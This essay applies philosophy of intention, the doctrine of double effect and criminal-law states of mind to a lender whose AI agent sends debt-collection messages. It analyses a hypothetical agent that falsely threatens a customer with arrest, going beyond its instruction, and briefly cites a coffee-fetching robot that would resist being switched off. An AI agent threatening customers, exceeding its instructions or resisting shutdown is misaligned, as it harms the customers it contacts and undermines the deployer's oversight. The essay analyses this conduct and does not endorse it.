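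Suppose the manager had instead typed, "Tell customers who are late that the police will arrest them unless they pay." The threat defines the class of messages she approved. An agent that sent a polite reminder would have disobeyed her, so she intends every message under this instruction as a threat, even though she has not read the messages and does not know who will receive them. If she knows that the police do not arrest people for missing a loan payment, she also intends each threat as a false one.

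The description that defines an act must be part of what the person is trying to do, not merely true of the result. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reports Anscombe's similar point that someone who kills a tyrant out of sexual jealousy, and not because he is a tyrant, has not committed tyrannicide. Likewise, a lender does not intend false threats merely because the agent has sent some.

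Mild language can also hide a defining harm. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, warns against disguising an action by renaming it, as when people call killing innocent people in a bombing "collateral damage". If everyone in the collections department knows that "the firm script" is the one about the police, then an instruction to use it is an instruction to threaten people.

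Some instructions fall between approving a class of acts defined by harm and approving one that only happens to include harmful acts. The manager might type, "Do whatever gets them to pay," thinking of threats as one possible method. A polite message that worked would satisfy her, so threats do not define the class. But like Maxwell, who guided the bombers to the pub without knowing which weapon they would use, she has a range of acts in mind and approves whichever one the agent chooses. She intends the agent to threaten any customer who won't pay otherwise. If threats never crossed her mind, she was only careless about what her instruction covered.

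A harm may be typical of a class of acts without being part of the definition of that class. Suppose a lender instructs an AI to telephone customers at work, and colleagues overhear nine calls out of ten. The tenth customer takes the call in an empty office and agrees to a repayment plan. If the lender is fully satisfied with that call, it did not intend colleagues to overhear the other nine.

But such a common harm raises the question of why the lender wanted the agent to call people at work at all. If the lender wanted these calls because people pay faster when they are embarrassed in front of colleagues, then it intended the embarrassment, and the call to the empty office was partly a failure. The higher the proportion of harmful calls, the less believable it is that the lender intended only "calls to workplaces". Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out such narrow descriptions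 of what someone intended the closeness problem. It arises mainly in deciding whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

The deployer does not intend a harm that is accidental to the class of actions it approved. In message B, the agent wrote to a customer at the address on her file, and a relative happened to open the letter. Most letters sent under the same instruction reach the right person, and the lender would have got everything it wanted if this one had reached her.

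Under the lender's actual instruction, the threat in message A is also accidental to the class, because the words do not mention threats and nothing suggests that the agent usually makes them. Only message B was authorized, but the lender intended neither A nor B as harmful. The harm in message C is even contrary to the definition of the class, since the manager asked for customers who were late and the agent chased one who was not. The lender therefore intended each message as an ordinary contact about an account, not as a threat, a disclosure or a false demand.

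Stuchlik explains that, for Anscombe, people do many things voluntarily but not intentionally, and have to answer for those too. They can even do something voluntarily without knowing it, if they preferred not to find out or carelessly failed to. A lender that avoids reading its agent's messages may therefore avoid intending the threats, but it will still have to answer for them.

### Aiming at one person and hitting another

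The customer in message C might also argue that the lender was aiming at people who were late and hit someone who wasn't. Criminal law has a doctrine for people who aim at one person and hit another. In Husak's standard example, Smith shoots at Black, misses, and kills White, a bystander in plain view. Courts in England and the United States convict Smith of murdering White, reasoning that his intention to kill Black transfers to White. Americans call this doctrine transferred intent and the English call it transferred malice, but German law rejects it.

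The doctrine can make a person guilty of murder even when someone else fired the shot. Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, describes the case of Armel Gnango, who exchanged shots with another man in a car park in 2007. The other man fired at Gnango and killed a passer-by, Magda Pniewska. The courts treated the gunfight as a joint crime and transferred the other man's intention from Gnango to Pniewska. Gnango was therefore guilty of murder, although he had been the intended target.

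Husak agrees that Smith deserves a murderer's punishment, but argues that the transfer is a fiction. Smith did not intend to kill White, and no textbook, article or case gives a satisfactory general statement of how an intention can move from one person to another. One American court said that the intention "follows the bullet", but that would make a murderer of a man who tried to shoot himself and killed a bystander, and Husak thinks he would not be one. Husak would drop the fiction and let judges sentence Smith as severely as a murderer. Tomlin objects that the name of the crime matters as well as the sentence, but also faults the doctrine because a conviction only for murdering White leaves out Black, whom Smith tried to kill.

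Even if one accepts the doctrine, it does little for the lender's customers, because it requires an initial intention to harm someone. Husak considers a hunter who shoots at a duck and kills a person. Nobody thinks the hunter's intention to kill the duck becomes an intention to kill a person. The manager's intention was more innocent than the hunter's. If it transferred from the customers who were late to the man in message C, it would still be only an intention to send someone a message about a payment plan.

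Transferred intent could matter if the manager had told the agent to threaten one named customer and the agent had threatened another customer with the same name. The doctrine is usually unnecessary when the instruction covers a class, because a manager who orders threats against everyone who is late already intends a threat against each of them, whoever they are. American courts have divided over whether a gunman who intends to kill one person and kills others too has murdered them all. That problem doesn't arise here, even if one instruction leads to a thousand threats, because the manager intended all of them.

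### Does the agent's selection add an intention?

A lender could accept all of this and still object that the agent did more than follow an instruction, because it chose this woman and wrote this threat. If doing so involved an intention, the lender never had it, and message A looks like the agent's act rather than the lender's.

People disagree about whether AI agents have aims of their own, but an assessor can work out what follows in either case. Suppose first that the agent does. Perhaps its training has left it with the aim of getting customers to pay by any method that works, and it threatens this woman because her records suggest that she frightens easily. It then has a reason for threatening her in particular, so in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms it has chosen her rather than merely picked her. Anscombe's question "Why?" would apply to the agent, and the answer would be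 a reason the manager had never heard.

A human collector could do the same. If the manager asks him to send reminders and he threatens a customer because he wants a bonus, the intention to threaten is his, and hiring him does not make it hers. She still intended him to contact customers who were late. If she had ordered him to threaten whoever was late, she would have intended this threat too, even though he decided whom to threaten first and enjoyed doing it. An agent with its own aims can therefore cause a harm that the lender did not intend, but those aims cannot cancel an intention the lender already had. This does not settle whether the agent's choice makes the lender less blameworthy.

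If the agent has no aims, and its selection of this customer and these words is more like the output of a sorting machine, then nobody intended message A as a threat. The lender can still say that it didn't intend one, but not that the threat was someone else's act. Davidson held that every action is intentional under some description. If so, a thing with no intentions performs no actions, and the threat can only be the lender's act. The manager threatened the customer by giving the instruction, much as Davidson's man alerted the prowler by flipping the switch. Her act was intentional under the description "contacting customers" but not under "threatening a customer". Duff doubts that every action is intentional under some description, because scratching one's nose is an action but may not be. Even so, it would be strange to treat a machine with no aims as a second person who came between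 the lender and its customer.

A deployer can intend a particular act even if the agent that chose it has no aims. A lender that ordered false threats and let a random-number generator select the recipients would intend every one of those threats, even though it had nothing against any of the recipients. The manager's intention likewise depends on the kind of message she asked for, which was one about payment plans.

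## Was the harm a means or a side effect?

Someone who causes a harm without intending it may still need a justification. The doctrine of double effect offers one for some harms, provided they are side effects and not means. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

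### The conditions and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that the theologian Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person who foresees that an action will have both a good and a bad effect may do it if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
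3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to be in proportion to it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people must also keep the harm as small as they can, even if they have to take extra risks or give up some of the benefit.

The usual illustration compares two bombers on the same side of a war, whose bombs will kill the same number of children. The terror bomber attacks a school so that the deaths will frighten the enemy's population into giving up. The strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. The children's deaths are the terror bomber's means of winning, so he fails the conditions on intention and means. The deaths do not help the strategic bomber achieve his aim, and he may be acting permissibly if the factory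 is important enough.

The example has a historical basis. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* reports that British orders in June 1940 required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and that by November the orders were to aim at the centre of a city.

Message B resembles the strategic bomber's attack. The lender wanted the letter to reach its customer, and the relative's reading it did not help the lender arrange a payment plan. The message would resemble the terror bomber's attack if the lender had written to shared addresses so that families would shame its customers into paying.

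### Three tests of intention

Bratman, who gave the bombers their best-known form, also gave three tests of whether a person intends an effect: whether they reason about how to bring it about, rule out plans that conflict with it, and adjust their conduct to secure it. The terror bomber has to find out when the school is full and which bombs will destroy it, oppose any planned troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, and follow the children if they move to another building. The strategic bomber doesn't need to do any of this, and will fly on to the factory even if the children move.

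These tests suit an assessor because they concern conduct, which leaves records. In the earlier example, a lender's agent phones customers at work. If the lender wants colleagues to overhear, it will ask which hours are busiest at the workplace, reject a proposal to begin each call with "Are you free to talk?", and move the calls to other hours if customers start going outside to take them. A lender that calls at work only because people are easier to reach there will do none of this.

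Philosophers also use a simpler test, under which an effect counts as intended if the person would have had any reason to act differently were it not going to occur. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, shows that this test can give the wrong answer. Suppose an army bombs a military facility only because the local people, grieving for civilians killed in the raid, will be slow to rebuild it. The raid would be pointless without the deaths, so the test counts them as intended. But Kamm argues that the army acts *because* the deaths will occur, not *in order to* cause them, provided the army would not take any extra step to kill the civilians if they survived.

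A lender might similarly find that customers keep to their payment plans only because relatives read the letters and nag them. On Kamm's view, the lender does not intend the disclosure if it would never do anything further to bring the disclosure about, such as printing "overdue account" on the envelope. That further step is much like the adjustment in Bratman's last test.

### When the agent picks the means

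Each bomber picks his own means. People often say that whoever intends an end intends the means to it, and this is generally true when one person carries out one plan. At the lender, however, the manager set the end and the agent picked the means. The customer who received message A paid because the threat frightened her, but the manager never planned to frighten her.

The lender did not intend the customer's fear, but that fear did bring about the payment. The case therefore meets Mangan's condition on intention but fails the condition on means, if that condition is read literally. On that reading, double effect cannot be a defence of message A, whatever the manager had in mind. But the usual reason for the condition is that a person must not use a bad means to a good end, and the manager was not using the threat for anything. It makes more sense to apply the condition to the means in her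 own plan. If she later discovers the threats and keeps the agent running because they work, they become part of that plan.

To judge whether the fear was a means for the agent, people can use the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which they can test on an AI system's behaviour without first deciding whether the system has a mind. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if it would find some other action just as good, provided that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed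 anyway.

The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, if it needs all of these to deliver the coffee. For message A, an investigator could ask whether the agent would have sent a polite reminder instead if it were certain to frighten the customer just as much. If so, her fear was a means for the agent. The relative's discovery in message B would fail the same test, because the agent would gain nothing by making it happen another way.

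Even then, the agent's means need not be the lender's. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) imagines a commander who has good reason to destroy a military facility even though it is beside a children's hospital. His only competent pilot wants to destroy the hospital and spread terror. McMahan thinks the commander may send him, since people in authority are generally responsible for what their subordinates do but not for their motives. This helps the lender only a little, because the pilot drops his bombs exactly where the commander wanted them, whereas the agent did something to the customer that the lender had not asked for. The false threat is part of what the agent did, so the lender still has to answer for it.

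### Three instructions

How far a lender intends the agent's means depends on what the lender ordered. Suppose the manager types only, "Collect the debts." She intends the agent to use some means, but she has no plan to threaten anyone. Suppose a colleague then proposes enclosing a leaflet explaining that the police do not arrest people for missing loan payments. A manager who was relying on threats of arrest would have to oppose the leaflet, because it would make the threats useless, but this manager has no reason to oppose it. If the agent threatens a customer, she may have been careless to say so little, but she did not intend the threat.

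"Collect the debts by any means" is harder to interpret. People often add "by any means" only for emphasis, and a manager who meant "try hard" has the same intention as before. But a manager may instead, like the one who typed "Do whatever gets them to pay," have threats in mind for customers who ignore the reminders. She then has a conditional intention, an intention to do something if a certain condition holds. It is a real intention even if every customer pays after the first reminder, because it already affects what she does; she would oppose the leaflet, for example.

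American law has accepted conditional intentions of this kind. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the accused's partner in a series of car robberies planned to use his gun only if a driver gave them trouble. The carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious harm, and the Supreme Court held that a conditional intent was enough.

A person can be willing to do something without having a conditional intention to do it. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes Bratman's remark that the strategic bomber might have been ready to bomb the school if he had had no other target. That might make us think less of him, but he hasn't planned to attack any school. A manager who would have agreed to threats if someone had suggested them is in the same position.

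The remaining case is a manager who means "any means" literally but never thinks of threats. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, describes a chief executive who says, "Do whatever it takes to win this contract." A subordinate then bombs a competitor's offices. Pruss argues that she intended some process that would win the contract but did not intend the bombing, which turned out to be that process. He therefore says she "accomplished" the bombing, and holds her responsible for it even if she did not expect it. He would revise double effect to forbid accomplishing certain evils, whether or not the person intended them.

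Pruss says the executive would not intend the bombing even if she knew the subordinate would choose it, because that knowledge might not help explain her order. This is plausible if she would have used the same words anyway. But if the manager adds "by any means" to make sure the agent can use threats, the threats help explain her words, so on Pruss's account they are part of her plan.

If the manager says "Collect the debts, but never by threats" and the agent uses threats anyway, she cannot have intended them unless her instruction was insincere, because her plan excluded them. An assessor might doubt her sincerity if she also set a target that nobody could reach without threats, or loosened the instruction whenever the threats stopped and collections fell. The prohibition also shows that she had thought of threats, which may count against her in judging what risk she knew she was taking.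 Since it covers only threats, if the agent instead lies about a discount that ends at midnight, her position is the same as if she had said only "Collect the debts".

The lender's actual instruction is much like this last one, because the word "agree" already excluded threats. The threat was therefore not the lender's means, even conditionally.

### The closeness problem

People can try to escape these conclusions by describing their means very narrowly, which raises the closeness problem. The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped by a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave while flood water rises behind them. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might argue that in using it they do not intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reports that Foot thought this ridiculous but admitted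 that it is hard to say where to draw the line. A harm that is very close to what someone aims at seems to be part of the aim, but nobody has found a satisfactory measure of closeness.

Jonathan Bennett, a critic of double effect, made the problem worse by pointing out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber has to make them seem dead somehow, and that because he does this by killing them, rather than with holograms or drugs, killing them is his means.

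This reply also works against a lender that orders threats of arrest and then says it wanted customers to pay, not to be afraid. The threats get people to pay by frightening them, so the fear is a means.

Delaney concedes that the reply fails in a case devised by Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress will surrender if his screens show nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The screens show only the explosions, so the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender, but bombing the civilians looks like terror bombing.

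A lender could be in a similar position if it told its agent to inform employers about customers' debts so that the employers would deduct instalments from the customers' wages. The lender needs the employers to know about the debts, but it doesn't need the customers to feel exposed, and it might say that their loss of privacy was a side effect.

Warren Quinn's repair of double effect, one of several, does not rely on closeness. Quinn asks whether someone deliberately involved the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement at least partly caused their harm. When both are true, he calls it direct agency, and he thinks it needs a stronger justification than other ways of causing harm. The terror bomber and the lender that writes to employers are both direct agents, even if they deny wanting the harm itself.

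Fischer and his co-authors object that the definition covers too many cases. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives there and a drunken driver kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, but nobody would put Jack in the same category as the terror bomber. If Quinn required the harm to come from exactly the aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack, the definition would no longer cover the terror bomber either, because he needed the children only to seem dead. Quinn therefore still needs a measure of closeness.

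Message C shows the same weakness. The lender deliberately involved the man in a demand for money, for its own purposes, which harmed him. If pressing someone for a debt he does not owe violates his rights, Quinn's definition puts an honest mistake in the records in the same category as a deliberate wrong. Fischer and colleagues consider limiting the definition to harms that the person foresaw. This would avoid that result but would not solve the problem of closeness.

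Delaney's own solution is to treat some intentions as inseparable. A rational person who intends to detonate a nuclear bomb over civilians cannot separate this from killing them, and so intends both. By the same reasoning, a lender that intends to tell an employer about a customer's debt also intends to expose the customer. Delaney admits that this reasoning applies only when two effects are too close to separate, and that he has no precise standard for when they are.

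The legal philosopher Ferzan approaches the problem by asking what an intention includes. Someone who intends to kill Sally intends to kill a person, because the intention includes everything "Sally" means to the killer, including that she is a human being. In the same way, nobody can intend to decapitate a man without intending to kill him. But Ferzan points out that if an intention includes more than the reasons for which someone acted, we can no longer tell from it exactly what those reasons were, and they may be what we cared about in the first place.

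A repair can also count too much as intended. If dropping the bombs and killing the children are a single event, the strategic bomber intends the killing too, and double effect no longer separates the two bombers. Pruss answers that an explosion causes deaths and is therefore a different event from them. The same distinction helps with the lender. An employer's learning of a debt is itself the customer's loss of privacy, so a lender that intends the first also intends the second. In message B, the relative's reading of the letter was a later effect of sending it. But the distinction helps much less with Foot's explorers, who can say that the death comes after the explosion.

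No repair has won general acceptance. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) defends double effect but acknowledges that a criterion of closeness is hard to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (Lee, 2025) argues that the strongest form of the objection may be an unsolved dilemma. Delaney also warns against "backsolving", or deciding first that an action was wrong and then classifying its effects as intended in order to fit that verdict. An assessor angry about message A could easily do this.

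### Classes with bland names

Approving a class of actions makes it easier for deployers to describe what they intended narrowly, because they can use a harmless-sounding feature to pick out the people an agent will harm. Pruss imagines a rich man who will give billions to famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and shoot the first mammal you see. The first one you see is the zookeeper. You shoot, and then explain that you intended to kill a mammal, not a human being.

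Suppose the lender tells its agent to "concentrate on the 500 customers with the highest response scores". Many of these customers are recently widowed and pay quickly because they cannot face an argument. If the lender does not know this, it does not intend to exploit them. Even after it finds out, it may say that it is pursuing high scorers who happen to be widowed.

Offering the lender a filter that replaces bereaved customers on the list with other customers would help settle the matter. If the lender accepts, the customers' bereavement was incidental to its plan. If it refuses because collections would fall, it is relying on these customers' distress to get paid, even if it describes the plan only in terms of "scores".

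### Proportion in a whole series

Double effect also requires a serious enough reason for allowing a side effect. The lender chose a class of messages, so an assessor has to decide whether to weigh the whole series or each message, and the results can differ. Pruss describes a manufacturer that makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. The illness prevented may justify the programme, even though vaccinating one of the patients who died only harmed that patient.

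Suppose the lender's 40,000 monthly messages help thousands of people agree to repayment plans they can afford, and 40 of the messages reveal a debt to someone else in the household. The harm done by the whole series may well be proportionate to the good. But if the customer in message B was going to pay the next morning anyway, her letter did no good and revealed her debt to her relative.

Conversely, an act can be worth the harm it causes even when the policy behind it is not. Imagine a policy of telephoning customers at work that embarrasses most of them and brings in little money. One call is still worth the embarrassment because it reaches a woman on the last day she can avoid losing her home.

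Every act in a series can look proportionate while the series as a whole does not. One more telephone call takes a minute of a customer's time and may prompt her to pay, but thirty calls in a week are harassment. This can happen only where the harms build on one another. If the good and the harm simply added up, a series of acts that each did more good than harm would do more good than harm overall.

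In judging the lender's own decision, the series matters most because that is what the lender chose. But a deployer could abuse this by defining the class broadly enough to hide a bad part of it. A lender might defend 500 humiliating calls by averaging them with 39,500 harmless letters. This defence fails because the lender had a duty to minimise harm and could have sent the letters without making the calls. An assessor should therefore weigh separately any part of the class that the deployer could have left out without an unreasonable burden.

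It also matters who benefits. Each vaccinated patient takes a small risk for their own protection, whereas much of the benefit of debt collection goes to the lender. That makes it harder for the lender to justify the harm to its customers by pointing to the total benefit.

### Does intention matter at all?

McMahan, who defends double effect, thinks it has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson raised an influential objection. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be very strange to answer that it depends on which deaths or damage he would intend, as if he had to examine his own intentions to find out whether he may drop the bombs. She thinks the answer depends on the facts about the target and the people near it.

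T. M. Scanlon agrees that intention does not normally settle whether an act is permissible. In his view, it shows what was wrong with the way the person decided. He adds that people can choose what to do but cannot simply choose what to see as a reason for doing it. Kamm also argues that a bad intention need not make a justified act wrong. She describes a bystander who rescues the victim of a street attack only because he wants to hurt the attacker, who is his enemy. The rescue is still permissible. Likewise, it is permissible for a manager to send a customer an ordinary reminder about a real debt, even while hoping that it spoils her day.

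McMahan replies that a pilot who is honestly asking what he may do usually hasn't formed an intention yet, so he has none to examine. If he already plans to terrorise people, we can tell him that he must not drop the bombs for that reason. McMahan's answer to Scanlon is that morality does not require people to act for the best reason, only to avoid acting for wrongful ones. People can deliberate about which reasons are acceptable and then act on those.

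McMahan also argues that the same objection applies to another distinction that critics such as Thomson rely on. Most of them think that killing is worse than letting someone die, even when the victim will die at the same moment either way. The victim gains nothing from being allowed to die rather than killed, yet it seems to matter which the other person does. If that fact about the person acting can matter, their intention might matter too.

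Some opponents of double effect also reject Thomson's argument about looking inwards. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, concludes that intentions do not in themselves make acts permissible or impermissible, but finds fault with the best-known arguments for this, including Thomson's. He thinks the strongest evidence for it is that attempts to prove the opposite have failed. He also separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person deserves blame and what the act reveals about their character. Intention may matter for blame and character even if it doesn't for permissibility.

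For an assessor, this narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides can agree that message A was wrong because it was a false threat, and that a lender that planned such threats would be open to harsher criticism than one that did not. Delegation also weakens the objection's comparison with the two bombers, who may make the same movements with different intentions. But when a deployer writes its intention into an instruction, the agent acts on it, so an agent told to frighten people will send different messages from one told to remind them.

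The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to the distinction between intending and foreseeing. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he proposed that, in exact moral and legal discussion, the word "intended" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. He thought it absurd to say that a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill an emperor does not intend to kill the other passengers, however much he regrets their deaths.

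The law partly follows Sidgwick. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes "oblique intent", which concerns the side effects of what someone directly intends. Under the English case *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was a virtually certain result of his act. American law often treats the same state of mind as knowledge, one step below purpose. Ashton considers oblique intent especially important for algorithms, because their crimes are more likely to be side effects than aims.

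Sidgwick was right that the revolutionary cannot excuse himself by saying he was aiming only at the emperor. But double effect does not excuse him either, since killing a trainload of passengers is out of proportion to his aim. And if we call all foreseen harm intended, we still need a way to distinguish the bomber who would follow the children to another building from the one who would not. Sidgwick's rule would also do little to help the customer in message A, because it covers only harm that people foresee, and nothing suggests that the lender foresaw the threat.

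### What double effect can settle for the lender

Double effect is most useful for judging an instruction before the agent acts on it. If the plan works only by frightening, shaming or deceiving customers, the lender cannot defend it by promising that few people will suffer or that the money will go to a good cause. An assessor can reach this conclusion from the instruction and the lender's conduct, without knowing which customers the agent will choose.

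The doctrine gives a much less complete answer about message B. The disclosure could be a side effect and still be unacceptable, just as a doctor may not give a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones even if he intends only to relieve the pain. The lender also needed a good enough reason and had to keep the harm small. Double effect does not specify what precautions this involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who defend the strategic bomber rarely mention any duty to warn civilians or move them away, although the customary law of war requires both where possible. A lender might similarly need to check that an address is private before sending a message there that mentions a debt. That requirement comes from customers' claims to privacy, so someone who rejects double effect could accept it too.

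In message C, the false demand was a side effect of relying on bad records, not a means to the lender's goal of recovering money that people owed. Whether relying on those records was excusable depends on how carefully the lender kept them.

The doctrine of double effect helps least with message A. The threat was not the lender's means, but the doctrine justifies harms that people foresee and accept for a good enough reason, and the lender never weighed this harm against anything. Whether it should have weighed it depends on what it knew about its agent when it left 40,000 messages a month unread.

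## What risk did the deployer knowingly run?

The lender intended none of the three harms, but people can deserve blame for harm they only expected, or should have expected. How much blame the people at the lender deserve depends on what they knew about their agent, and when they knew it.

### Four states of mind

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws, sets out the four states of mind that criminal lawyers distinguish. A person causes harm purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to be aware of one. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable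 person would behave.

The definition of recklessness includes a judgement about whether the risk was worth taking. A surgeon who performs an operation knowing that one in five patients dies during it is not reckless if the patient would certainly die without it. The definition of knowledge does not include this judgement, so a person can knowingly cause harm and still have a good reason. The Code deals with such reasons under separate defences.

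Negligence under the Code is also harder to prove than in a civil claim, where any failure to take reasonable care is usually enough, so a customer suing the lender for compensation would have less to prove than a prosecutor. Criminal statutes vary in what they require. One US hacking offence, for example, covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly.

English courts draw the lines slightly differently, and a jury may treat as intention roughly what the Code calls knowledge. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son across a room, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer an intention to cause serious injury if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of it. The House of Lords held that this standard was too low, and that the jury could infer intention only if death or serious injury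 was virtually certain and Woollin had realised it. The court replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. The fire spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The boys had expected the newspapers to burn out on the concrete. Under the law at the time they were reckless anyway, because an ordinary adult would have seen the risk. The House of Lords abandoned that rule and quashed their convictions. A person is now reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know of, to take that risk.

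This English rule does not require the risk to be substantial. Suppose the lender knows that each letter has a very small chance of revealing a debt. In the United States it could argue that the risk was too small to count, but in England it would have to argue that running the risk was reasonable. Under either rule, a manager who never thought about false threats cannot be reckless about them. Like the boys, she is at most negligent.

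### Choosing not to find out

This seems to reward a manager for not thinking, but the doctrine of wilful blindness limits the reward. Under that doctrine, the law treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and took steps to avoid confirming it.

The US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company had bought a rival's deep fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him that it was a copy, and he found no problem. The court held that the company had been wilfully blind, which requires that a person believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and act deliberately to avoid learning of it. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule but does not require deliberate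 avoidance. Under that rule, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not.

Leaving 40,000 messages unread does not meet the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*. The manager may sincerely believe that the agent is polite, and a lender that lacks the staff to read everything has not deliberately avoided learning what the agent wrote. She would be wilfully blind if she suspected that the agent was threatening people and either cancelled a weekly sample of its messages to avoid seeing them or sent complaints to an inbox that nobody opened.

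Even without such steps, ignorance protects a manager only in part. If she suspects nothing because she has never looked, she may still be negligent, since a reasonable lender would read some of the messages.

### The arithmetic of 40,000 messages

Suppose that one message in 2,000 reveals a debt to a relative, as message B did. If *p* is the chance that a message does this and *n* is the number of messages, the expected number of disclosures is *np*. If the messages are also independent of one another, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0005, the results are:

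| Messages | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

The chance that a month passes without a disclosure is about one in 490 million. If the agent sends its messages evenly through the month, the chance of at least one disclosure passes 50% shortly after the first day and reaches 99% within a week.

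A lender might first run a pilot of 1,000 messages and, if nothing went wrong, conclude that the agent was safe. But at this rate 61% of such pilots would be clean, and a clean result would also be unsurprising if the true rate were somewhat higher. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. For 1,000 messages that is about 0.3%, or 120 disclosures a month in full use. Harm was practically certain, but a manager who relied on the pilot would probably not be *aware* of that.

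The calculation also depends on the messages being independent. Suppose instead that nearly all disclosures come from a fault in importing addresses, which occurs in one month out of ten and sends 200 letters to the wrong homes. The average is still 20 disclosures a month, but nine months out of ten have none. A lender that understood this would know it was taking a risk each month, but would not be practically certain of causing harm in any particular month. An assessor therefore needs to know how errors arise, as well as how often.

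### One message or the whole campaign

Whether the lender is a knowing wrongdoer if it knows the rate of one in 2,000 depends on how much of its conduct is counted. Under the Code, a person must be practically certain that "his conduct" will cause the result, but the Code does not specify how much conduct to count. The chance of harm from the letter in message B was 0.05%, far below practical certainty, while harm from the month's campaign was almost certain.

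The whole campaign is a better unit than the single message for judging what risk the lender knowingly ran, as it is for judging proportion, because the campaign is what the lender chose. If only single messages counted, a deployer could also avoid being treated as knowing about almost any harm by having its agent act in small enough steps.

The choice of unit matters less for deciding whether the risk was justified. The usual legal test is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* states that a risky choice is negligent if and only if the loss, discounted by its probability, outweighs the burden of avoiding it. Suppose a disclosure does £500 of harm, and checking addresses would cost 5p a message and prevent nine disclosures in ten. The check would prevent 22.5p of expected harm for 5p on one message, and £9,000 for £2,000 across the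 campaign. The comparison comes out the same because both amounts are 40,000 times larger for the campaign.

The result is different when a precaution has a fixed cost. Suppose that the lender could prevent the same disclosures by spending £3,000 once to change its software. Nobody would spend £3,000 to avoid 22.5p of expected harm from one letter, but the change would prevent that much expected harm within the first two weeks of the campaign. An assessor who judged each letter separately would excuse the lender for not making the change. Many of the most useful precautions available to software deployers are one-time changes that cover every future act, so judging deployers act by act would require too little of them.

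If the lender has taken every reasonable precaution and 20 disclosures a month remain, it is practically certain that it will cause harm, but it is not reckless because the risk is justified. If it knows the rate and ignores the £3,000 change, it is consciously taking an unjustified risk. That is recklessness in England, and probably in the United States too, provided the court considers the campaign as a whole when judging whether the risk was substantial. It is harder to say whether the lender is then as culpable as someone who knowingly exposes one particular customer.

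### Knowing how many but not whom

A company that starts a large construction project can predict from experience that some workers will be badly hurt, and a manufacturer can predict that its product will injure some buyers, though neither knows who. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this statistical knowledge. He distinguishes it from knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person, and argues that the law is right to treat it more leniently.

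A central reason is that size alone could otherwise turn careful people into knowing wrongdoers. Forty small lenders that each send 1,000 messages a month will together cause 20 disclosures, as many as one lender that sends 40,000. Each small lender has only a 39% chance of causing any, so none is practically certain to do harm. If the forty merge and change nothing else, the new company is practically certain to do harm. It would be strange if the merger made the managers much worse people, since every customer is as safe as before.

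Another reason is that a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road can brake and still finish the journey, whereas a construction company usually cannot prevent every injury without giving up the project. Simons argues that a company that weighs the remaining injuries against the value of the building may do so carefully enough not to deserve liability.

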